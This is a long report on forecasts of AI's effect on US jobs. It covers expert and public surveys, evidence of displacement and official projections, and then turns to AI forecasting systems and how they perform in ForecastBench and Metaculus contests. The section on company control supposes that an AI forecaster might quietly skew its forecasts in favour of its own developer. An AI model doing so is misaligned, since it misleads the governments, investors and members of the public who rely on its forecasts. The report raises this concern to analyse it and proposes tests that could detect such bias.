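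The average economist gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters expected slightly slower progress, giving the slow scenario 45% and the rapid one 13%. The public gave the rapid scenario 18%. The table shows each group's median forecasts for 2050. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Forecast for 2050 | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
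|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth, central | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Annual economic growth, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour force participation, central | 58.3% | 60% | 58.2% | 60% |
| Labour force participation, rapid scenario | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10%, central | 75% | 75% | 74.5% | 75% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10%, rapid scenario | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

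When the survey began, economic growth was about 2.4% and labour force participation was a little over 62%. Most economists expected AI to improve greatly but the economy to stay close to its past trends. Their most common explanation was that earlier technologies, such as electricity and personal computers, took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips.

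An extra percentage point of growth would make the US economy 25% larger by 2050 in the economists' rapid scenario than in their central forecast. Growth of 3.5% and labor force participation of 55% would be large changes, but the United States has seen similar growth before, and participation was also much lower before women entered the workforce in large numbers.

The survey's most quotable result is that rapid progress would cost about 10 million jobs by 2050. Karger and his colleagues calculated it by comparing the economists' rapid and slow scenarios:

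Fall in participation with rapid progress: 62 − 55 = 7 points

Fall in participation with slow progress: 62 − 59.2 = 2.8 points

Difference: 4.2% of 270 million adults ≈ 11 million people

They rounded this down to 10 million because the calculation is imprecise. It counts people who would no longer be working or looking for work, and it applies only to a scenario that economists thought had a 14% chance. The same calculation for the economists' central forecast of 58.3% gives about 2.4 million.

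Economists expected unemployment to reach only 6% in 2050 even with rapid AI progress, while the AI specialists expected 8%. The economists' two forecasts are compatible because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. A government that watched only the unemployment rate could miss much of the change in employment.

The economists also ranked occupations by how much they expected employment to grow or shrink by 2030. Their rankings had no visible relationship with Eloundou's exposure scores. They expected employment to grow in personal care and health, and to shrink among clerks and machine operators, even though chatbots can't operate machines.

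### What the economists disagree about

Forecasters might disagree about jobs because they disagree about how fast AI will improve, or about what effects the same AI would have. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that the main disagreement was about the speed of progress. Karger and his colleagues tested this with a variance decomposition, which divides the total spread of the forecasts among its sources.

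An invented example shows the idea. An economist's central forecast of participation should be:

(chance of rapid progress × participation if it happens) + (chance of slower progress × participation in that case)

Suppose two economists both expect participation of 55% with rapid progress and 59% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 7% chance and the other 20%. Their central forecasts are 58.7% and 58.2%, half a percentage point apart. Suppose instead that they agree on a 14% chance of rapid progress, but one expects participation of 60% with it and 61% without it, while the other expects 50% and 57%. Their forecasts are then 60.9% and 56%, almost five points apart.

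The real forecasts were much more like the second case. These are the shares of the total variance in the economists' forecasts:

| Source of the spread | Growth in 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the outcome at a given speed of AI progress | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement among economists about the outcome at a given speed | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the speed | 4.9% | 3.5% |
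| Disagreement among economists about the speed | 0.3% | 0.2% |

If economists agreed on how fast AI would improve, nearly all their disagreement about labor force participation would remain, so AI researchers' dates for human-level AI can't settle what will happen to jobs. Forecasting employment requires people who know how firms adopt technology, how customers respond to lower prices and what particular occupations involve. Choosing the right economist wouldn't be enough either, because most of the spread in forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Evidence about adoption and hiring would probably help more than another panel of experts.

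The decomposition has limits. Economists who agree about AI may still disagree about ageing or immigration, and the method counts this as disagreement about outcomes. That could matter a great deal for the result on participation in 2050. The method also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it misses disagreement about which is more likely. This probably makes little difference to the result for growth in 2030, since the economists' median forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart.

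A later survey supports the main finding. In February 2026, members of LEAP, the expert panel described earlier, rated rapid progress as more likely than Karger's respondents had, but made much the same economic forecasts.

### The policies each group preferred

Karger and his colleagues also asked whether the government should adopt six policies. The table shows the share of each group in favour.

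| Policy | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| "Manhattan Project" to speed up AI | 55.8% | 34.6% | 21.1% | 44.6% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Tax on heavy users of electricity for AI | 30.5% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 55.2% |
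| Guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

The public was four times as likely as economists to support a job guarantee, although the two groups made fairly similar forecasts for the economy. Few economists supported the guarantee, even though they thought it would raise labor force participation more than any of the other policies. Better forecasts would therefore not resolve the policy debate, because people also disagree about costs and the proper role of government.

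### Doubts about the sample and the scenarios

The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 completed the survey, and 121 of those met the criteria for inclusion. The economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European than the people invited. Karger and his colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, which made little difference. But only two of the 69 economists came from the group of very well-known economists, so the survey can't show what leading economists think.

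The sample of AI specialists is a bigger concern. According to Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a blog post by a superforecaster who took part, only 30 of the 2,209 AI industry staff on the initial list responded. Employees who expected AI to transform the economy within a few years may have been less willing to spend a day on a survey. If so, the gap between economists and the AI industry is larger than the results suggest.

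The blogger gave rapid progress a 49% chance and expected the economy to grow by 32% a year between 2030 and 2050, reasoning that human-level AI would act like a huge increase in population. The blogger also disputes treating AI's abilities and its adoption as separate. Existing firms may be slow to adopt AI, but sufficiently capable AI could run new firms that replace them. This is a good reason to doubt the 2050 forecasts in the rapid scenario, since past technologies could not start their own companies, but it matters much less for the 2030 forecasts.

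Respondents may also have relied too heavily on past trends. The survey displayed historical data prominently beside each question, and Karger and his colleagues accept that this could have pulled forecasts towards those trends. Thinking Aides' *Groupthink*, a personal blog post written with help from AI, objects that the wording was too hard for the public. Some questions asked people to predict what a panel of experts would conclude, which is harder than giving their own view.

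### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest signs of displacement so far are among workers early in their careers. In a 2025 study of US payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers since generative AI became widespread. In August 2026, Stanford researchers estimated that employment in this group was about 19% below where it would otherwise have been, according to Faisal (2026), *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*.

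Danish evidence complicates the explanation that AI is replacing junior staff. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard looked for the same pattern in Denmark's official registers of who works for which employer. Karger and colleagues report that the pair found a similar decline among young workers, but that it was not strongly linked to whether a firm had adopted generative AI. If AI were the cause, the firms using it should have cut junior staff the most. Something else, such as weaker demand for the firms' services, could have reduced hiring whether or not they used AI.

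The Danish result doesn't completely rule out AI as a cause of reduced junior hiring. A firm that hasn't adopted AI may still hire fewer juniors because it expects to adopt it soon, or because it is losing customers to a rival that has adopted it.

Broader measures show little effect. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, describes the labour market effects so far as small and somewhat mixed. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. But a few occupations have shrunk quickly. The number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, as the Daily Herald reported, while total employment grew by 0.8%.

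*Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs found AI layoffs were hurting workers aged 35 and over the most. Young people may have more trouble getting a first job in an occupation exposed to AI, while older people may suffer more after losing one.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Lichtenberg reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month. US employers lay off about 1.6 million people in a typical recent month, so companies attributed roughly 0.3% of layoffs to AI.

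The count could be much too low if AI mainly affects hiring, because it leaves out jobs that employers never advertised and positions they didn't refill when people left. Goldman Sachs separately modelled the net effect and estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month.

The count could also include layoffs that AI did not cause. An employer with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. Others cut staff to pay for AI that may not be doing the work of the people they laid off. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced job cuts, said in April 2026 that the money for these jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs.

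Employers' explanations for job cuts vary widely from month to month in Challenger's figures. Employers attributed a record 38,579 cuts to AI in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. In November the number rose to 20,992, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. That increase is too large to reflect a one-month change in AI's ability to replace people. A handful of large announcements can dominate the total, and some concern cuts planned years ahead. In November the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*.

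The November increase may still be informative. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Challenger as observing that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI. If automation is spreading beyond technology companies, employment in the affected occupations should fall over the next few years, and those figures will be better evidence than the reasons companies give in press releases.

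### Why low unemployment doesn't rule out later displacement

US unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, though economists had expected them to add 90,000. Announced job cuts from January through November were 41% lower than in the same period of 2025. There was no wave of mass layoffs in 2026, which counts against anyone who predicted one for that year.

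But large losses in a small group barely affect the national figures. Suppose two million young people worked in highly exposed occupations and 19% of them lost their jobs. That would be 380,000 people, but only about 0.2% of total US employment. Gains elsewhere can also hide losses. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment connected to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Those jobs will end when the buildings are finished, and a laid-off graphic designer can't easily take one in the meantime.

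Judging by past automation, the timing of AI's effect on jobs may also depend on the next recession. Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, stayed stable while the economy was growing but fell sharply in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never recovered. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. Firms may put off unpopular layoffs until falling sales force them to act.

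Goldman Sachs does not expect a recession in 2027, and it expects AI displacement to have a larger effect in later years. This forecast is plausible, but it could become impossible to disprove if the lack of a recession can always explain why the job losses haven't appeared. It would be easier to test if the bank stated in advance how much more employment should fall in occupations exposed to AI than in others during a recession. An equal fall in both would be strong evidence against the forecast.

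Sceptics explain the job market's stability differently. Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology", one whose effects will spread slowly and leave people with plenty to do. The writer Richard Hanania adds that managers keep staff for reasons unrelated to output, such as wanting someone to share the blame. Dario Amodei, whose warning about entry-level jobs has yet to be proved right or wrong, has since suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, people may do more of the remaining 10%. Current employment data fit these views and Goldman Sachs's forecast about equally well.

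### How official projections treat AI

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that US employment will grow by 5.9 million, or 3.5%, between 2025 and 2035, much more slowly than in the previous decade. AI is one possible reason, and Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) mentions another, a sharp fall in immigration.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts its projections for AI one occupation or industry at a time. Its staff start with past trends and research where generative AI is likely to change them, according to *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*. They expect generative AI to reduce employment in several office occupations and to have mixed effects on computing jobs. In the latest projections, office and administrative jobs shrink by 4%, while computer and mathematical jobs grow by 7.3%. AI also creates work, for example by adding to demand for electricity and data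 centres.

These adjustments look small beside recent changes. A year earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected that office and administrative employment would fall by 3.9% over ten years, so another year of AI progress hardly changed the figure. The bureau projects that the number of customer service representatives will fall by an average of about 14,000 a year, roughly a ninth of the loss in the year to May 2025. That year may have been unusual, but the difference matters to anyone considering the occupation.

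In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares economic forecasts for Congress, included a specific productivity gain from AI in its main forecast for the first time, according to Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The office doesn't expect a large exit from the workforce. It projects labor force participation of about 62% in the late 2040s, while the economists' central forecast for 2050 is 58.3%. Most of that gap is due to factors other than AI, since the economists expected only 59.2% even if AI progress was slow.

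The Washington paper argues that the office has counted the gain too early. US labour productivity has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022, up from 1.3% between 2013 and 2019, but the paper attributes the increase to firms shedding workers they had kept during the pandemic. None of six measures of AI use across industries helped explain the increase. Carollo and colleagues also think it probably began for reasons that predate generative AI.

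These findings concern the past, so they don't rule out a later gain from AI. But Congress is already using the forecast to plan its budgets, and a small error would be expensive. The paper estimates that each 0.1-point change in annual productivity growth alters the federal deficit by about $300 billion over ten years. If the recent improvement disappeared entirely, the government would have to borrow up to $2.2 trillion more.

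## AI systems as forecasters

AI forecasters can answer a question in minutes, and by mid-2026 the best were about as accurate as top human forecasters on short-term questions. If they are as accurate on questions about AI and jobs, they could supply far more forecasts on those subjects than people will.

### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters are general models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with extra software that developers call a scaffold, which guides them through research. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that respiratory infections such as colds would halve in the United States by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subordinate agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7% and listed 212 sources, at a cost of $8.

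Cassi AI's system, one of the most accurate, works in four steps, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*:

1. Break the question into smaller ones and write search queries.
2. Retrieve recent material and discard anything irrelevant or out of date.
3. Have several models make forecasts.
4. Have another model examine their reasoning and produce the final probability.

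Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good scaffolding improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Most winning bots in its contests combine several forecasts, adjust the result for calibration and avoid extreme probabilities.

Metaculus also runs simple bots of its own. It gives them all the same prompt, with instructions to describe how the event could happen and how it could fail to happen, and to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for most questions, but human forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and a bot that follows it on questions about AI could easily make the same mistake.

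### Why live contests count for more

Researchers can test a forecaster quickly on questions that already have answers, but an AI system may have seen those answers in training. Its web searches can also turn up pages written or updated after the event. Several papers have used such tests to argue that AI beats superforecasters. Metaculus says in *AI forecasting in 2026* that it distrusts these results, partly because many of the papers admit that information leaked.

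In a live contest nobody knows the answers yet, so the models can't have learned them. But organisers must wait for events to happen, so nearly all the evidence about AI forecasters comes from questions that are resolved within months.

### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's live test, ForecastBench, has two kinds of question. Software generates "dataset" questions from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. "Market" questions come from prediction sites and often concern one-off events, which makes them a better test of judgement.

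In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters. If Cassi's system, the best AI entrant, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap like the one observed about 41% of the time. The figure was 14% to 16% for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, so the case for their parity is weaker. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, the first AI system to do so. The institute thinks the results fit parity better than AI superiority.

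AI systems nearly matched superforecasters sooner than most people expected. By October 2026, Harford reports, the best system was only 0.1 points behind them on ForecastBench's 100-point accuracy index. The trend line in the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had pointed to parity in November 2026. In LEAP, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2033.

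### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus compares people and bots more directly, by having both answer the same new questions. In its spring 2026 contest, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It then compared the professionals' combined forecasts with the combined forecasts of ten leading bots. It chose those bots by their results on the other questions, so that luck on the 99 shared questions couldn't affect the selection.

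The table shows the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. Zero would mean that the teams did equally well.

| Contest | Bot team's score | Statistically significant lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
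| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points in more than nine contests out of ten. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding weaker bots made the combined forecast much worse.

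AI systems have become much better at forecasting since 2023. In a live tournament that year, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than a forecaster who always answers 50%, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026).

### Good Judgment's objections

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result. The company has an obvious interest in doing so, but the institute accepts its main point. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, and today's AI systems answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty that becomes less reliable every month. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often.

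These objections apply less to Metaculus, where the human forecasts are new each season. When Good Judgment replied in July, it could still cite the professionals' large leads there. The spring and summer results, which came out later, are now the better evidence for parity.

Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying. ForecastBench shows entrants the prediction site's probability from ten days before forecasts are due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the figures it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the market's forecasts and found that 442 did significantly worse. Only an entry from Cassi and the superforecasters' median plausibly did better. Copying therefore can't easily explain Cassi's success, but it may explain much of weaker systems' performance.

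This matters for forecasts about jobs, because few questions about employment in 2040 have an active market to copy. On market questions, the institute's own simple models scored 68.1 when given the market's probability. Without it, they scored 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%. Those models lack the research tools of the best systems, so the best systems probably depend less on a market than this gap suggests.

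### Long-term and conditional questions

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now matches top forecasters on ordinary questions and asks how much less accurate it is on other kinds. Forecasts about AI and employment combine most of the difficulties that those other kinds of questions pose.

Forecasts about AI often look decades ahead, and nobody has a track record at that range. Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the probability of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. He supports such a treaty and remained hopeful because he thought the question was unlike those on which AI forecasters have proved themselves. He may well be right, but he admits that it looks bad to reject the first forecast that seriously challenged his views.

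Many of the most useful questions are conditional, such as what will happen to employment if AI advances quickly. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not tell a government what a policy would do. In an invented example, there is a 20% chance that AI displaces many workers. Unemployment will be 8% if it does and 4% if it doesn't, and retraining has no effect on either figure. The government is 80% likely to fund retraining if the displacement happens and 20% likely if it doesn't. The correct conditional forecasts are then:

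Unemployment if the government funds retraining: 6%

Unemployment if it does not: about 4.2%

Displacement causes both retraining and unemployment, so a careless reader would wrongly conclude that retraining causes unemployment. An AI forecaster could separate the effects of retraining and displacement by making forecasts for many combinations of circumstances, which would take people far too long. Checking those forecasts is harder, since nobody can rerun a labour market. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. Success in Freeciv would be encouraging but indirect evidence that AI can forecast the effects of employment policy.

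### Can AI forecast AI?

Good forecasters have been unusually bad at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one in September, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.90. Superforecasters also underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did, so matching superforecasters does not show that an AI system can forecast AI progress well.

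Researchers have begun to examine narrower skills, as in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026). But to forecast AI progress, a system that could predict the result of every experiment would still need to estimate how much companies will spend on research and whether governments will restrict it.

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that models' accuracy varied by subject, and that giving them news articles helped on some subjects and hurt on others. The models sometimes gave too much weight to rumours or recent events, or lost track of how the question defined its terms. Today's systems are much better, but all of these mistakes are likely in forecasts of human-level AI, because rumours about unreleased models are common and definitions of human-level AI are vague and vary widely.

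Alexander is more hopeful about what AI forecasters might eventually do than Narayanan and Kapoor, who think trained people are already close to the limit in forecasting events such as elections because so much depends on chance. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander suggests that whether AI will take most jobs by 2050 could be highly predictable in principle. Sports leagues keep results uncertain by trying to match teams evenly, but nobody designs the labour market to be uncertain. A forecaster who understood AI and economics well enough might know almost everything relevant.

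Alexander's argument seems stronger for what AI will be able to do than for how many jobs it will take, because job losses also depend on laws and elections. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) points to predictions published in 2021 by Kokotajlo, who correctly foresaw chatbots and AI agents but wrongly expected the internet to split into separate ideological networks. Nardo doubts that people who predicted AI's abilities well will do as well on questions such as whether job losses will cause a populist backlash. The same caution should apply to AI systems with a good record on test scores.

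### Company control and shared errors

Most AI forecasting systems depend on models from the companies whose future they would be forecasting. A bias towards those companies could stay hidden for a long time. If a model gave human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 when the evidence supported 20%, neither outcome would show that the forecast was too high, and the higher figure might attract investors. Contest organisers could look for bias using questions that resolve sooner. They could ask rival companies' models to forecast all the companies' revenue and test results, then check whether each model's forecasts were too favourable to its own developer.

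Users could also lose the benefit of averaging if they all consult similar models. Suppose each forecaster is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For *n* forecasters, the typical error of the average is:

10 × √(*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

The average of ten forecasts is typically wrong by about 3.2 points if the forecasters' errors are unrelated, and by about 9.1 points if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. At that correlation, averaging a thousand forecasts reduces the error only to 8.9 points.

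Alexander's question about colds shows how hard it is to tell whether two AI forecasts are independent. FutureSearch gave 7%, and a second AI forecaster, from the company Preseen, gave 8.8%. Their agreement is reassuring if the two systems reached their answers separately, but much less so if they used similar models and read the same web pages. A human superforecaster's estimate of 5–10% was probably better confirmation.

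Some evidence suggests that combining models can work. *Foresight Arena* describes a 2024 experiment in which the combined forecasts of 12 models were about as accurate as those of 925 people. Some developers also choose models that tend to disagree. For example, one bot in the spring Metaculus contest included xAI's Grok because its forecasts correlated weakly with those of the other models. But if a newspaper, a bank and a ministry each bought a forecast from a different company, they might never discover that all three came from the same underlying model.

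### What people lose by handing forecasting over

Harford compares asking AI for a forecast to asking it for an essay. The result may be excellent, but the person who asked misses the thinking involved in producing it. A good scenario-planning exercise brings experts and decision-makers together to consider possibilities they would otherwise ignore. Harford also cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

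Discussion doesn't always have such effects. In the 2022 tournament, four months of argument about AI changed few minds. But officials who buy a forecast that clerical employment will fall by a fifth may not have considered which towns would suffer most, or what evidence should make them change their plans. They could keep some of the benefit by writing down their own forecasts and reasons before seeing the AI system's answer.

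## What the public expects, and what forecasts do to people who hear them

Most people hear predictions about AI from the news and never consult a forecaster, whether human or AI. These predictions may change how they vote or what they study, or may have no effect.

### What the polls have found

In June 2026 the polling organisation Pew Research Center (2026) asked US adults whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the country over the next 20 years. Of those asked, 71% expected fewer jobs, up from 64% in August 2024, and 5% expected more.

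Young adults changed their minds the most. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that 73% of people under 30 now expect fewer jobs, up from 61% two years earlier. Among people aged 65 and over, the share rose from 58% to 63%.

By contrast, the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in general jumped from 38% to 52% in the months after ChatGPT's release and has hardly changed overall since then. Among people under 30, however, it has risen from 42% to 55% since 2023, while among those aged 50 to 64 it has fallen from 59% to 47%.

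Swedes seem less pessimistic about jobs, though they answered a question about a more extreme outcome. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, asked 1,026 people in 2024 whether AI would cause "a very large increase in unemployment". About 41% thought it would, and 28% expected this within ten years. Someone who thinks AI will eliminate one job in fifty could say yes to the American question and no to the Swedish one.

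Many of the Swedes who expected harm also expected benefits. The researchers grouped respondents by their pattern of answers. In one group, which made up 42% of the total, most people expected mass unemployment, but even more expected AI to bring major medical breakthroughs.

Pessimism about jobs is also common in Germany and Italy. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in those two countries and the United States in late 2024. Two-thirds expected AI to reduce the number of jobs within five years, and about a quarter expected an increase.

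These opinions may not be very firm. When Battiston and colleagues asked people to describe AI's effect on work in their own words, only 37% gave a pessimistic answer and 30% didn't know. Fewer than a quarter could identify how chatbots such as ChatGPT work, even though they had only three options and were offered a small payment for a correct answer.

### Why the public expects more job losses than AI experts do

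AI experts are less worried about jobs than the public is. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* found that in 2024, 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39% of AI experts. A third of the experts expected little difference, and 19% expected more jobs. The public's greater worry seems odd given that, in the LEAP surveys, the public usually expected slower AI progress than experts did.

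Part of the puzzle comes from treating ability and employment as the same thing. In Sweden, only 28% of respondents thought AI would ever do every type of job as well as people, a smaller share than expected mass unemployment. Those answers are compatible, because AI could put many people out of work even if it still couldn't do most jobs. The public also doesn't always expect less of AI than experts do. In the American survey, 40% of the public thought AI would be able to think for itself within 20 years, while 48% of the experts thought this unlikely.

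The answers about particular occupations are more revealing. The table shows the share of each group that expected fewer jobs.

| Occupation | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Journalists | 59% | 60% |
| Truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Lawyers | 23% | 38% |
| Teachers | 43% | 31% |
| All US jobs | 64% | 39% |

The experts were at least as pessimistic as the public about every occupation here except teaching, so they probably expect more new jobs to make up for the losses. About three-quarters of them also thought AI was extremely or very likely to make people more productive, compared with 17% of the public. People who doubt that AI will raise productivity have less reason to expect lower prices and higher demand to create new jobs.

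The form of the question also matters, because people who expect "fewer jobs" could mean a slight decline or a collapse. In the survey by Karger and his colleagues, which asked for numbers, the public expected slightly more adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 than the economists did. The economists may have allowed more for an ageing population, but these results don't suggest that the public expects a much larger loss of work than the economists do.

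Distrust of employers could explain some of the remaining gap. People who think managers will replace staff with AI even where it does the work badly can expect both heavy job losses and little gain in productivity without contradicting themselves. The polls' questions about jobs didn't mention employers, so they can't test this. In Sweden, people with less education were less likely to be optimists. Fors Connolly and colleagues similarly suggest that these people may doubt they will share in the benefits.

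Personal stakes seem to explain less. Among Americans aged 65 and over, 63% expect fewer jobs, compared with 74% of those aged 30 to 49. The gap should be much larger if fear for their own jobs drove people's answers, since retired people have no jobs to lose. Many AI experts earn their living from the technology, which gives them a reason to be optimistic, but 55% of experts at universities thought AI would be good for the country, close to the 63% at private companies and well above the public's 17%.

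### Worry about oneself, the country and politics

People worry more about the country's jobs than about their own. In surveys in the United States and Germany before ChatGPT's release, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that most respondents saw automation and digital technology as a major threat to overall employment, while a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. Both views could be right, because it would be a national disaster if a quarter of workers lost their jobs, even though the rest had been right to feel safe.

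But people's personal fears look greater when they have to give a probability. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2023) asked 4,284 US workers in spring 2022 how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation within ten years. The average answer was about 35%, rising to nearly 50% among workers under 40 in the top tenth of earners.

So far, those estimates look much too high. The layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 amount to roughly one for every 800 US workers. That count leaves out jobs lost to other kinds of automation and people who couldn't find a first job, and more than half of the ten years remain. Even so, job losses would have to speed up enormously for a third of workers to lose their jobs this way by 2032.

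Neither kind of worry has made AI a leading political issue. At the end of 2025, only about 0.6% of Americans named technology as the country's most important problem. But when a survey by Battiston and colleagues raised the subject, 64% of respondents who saw no political message wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45% said they were willing to sign a petition. Only about 3% of the whole sample signed one.

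The 3% probably understates how many people care, because to sign, respondents had to finish the survey and then follow a link to another website. But voting also takes effort, so a party deciding whether to campaign on AI would be unwise to assume that everyone who tells a pollster they are worried will vote on the issue.

### When people hear a date for powerful AI

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether forecasting an earlier date makes people more worried. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Each of three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read no date.

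All participants then estimated when AI would take over their own job and other people's, rated how worried they were about losing work, and gave their views on policies such as retraining and a universal basic income. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the forecasts had little effect on which policies people supported or when they expected to lose their jobs.

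Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) found that reading a forecast raised worry modestly when the three groups that read one were combined. But its abstract states that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern. UC Merced's news article says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is misleading. Of the three forecast dates, only the most distant, 2060, significantly raised worry on its own.

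Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the 2060 forecast more believable than the 2026 one. That is plausible, but the result doesn't establish that the 2060 forecast worried people more. If the groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that divides opinion evenly, a gap between two groups of that size is statistically significant only if it exceeds about 5.6 percentage points. If the 2060 forecast raised worry by six points and the 2026 forecast by five, only the 2060 effect would be significant, though the two would differ by just one point. The experiment could also have missed small effects on policy views.

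Respondents had good reason not to change their expectations because of a single forecast. Experts' dates for human-level AI vary by decades, and many earlier dates passed without it. In 2024, some respondents read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026 and still did not expect to lose their jobs any sooner. That looks sensible so far, since US unemployment is still low.

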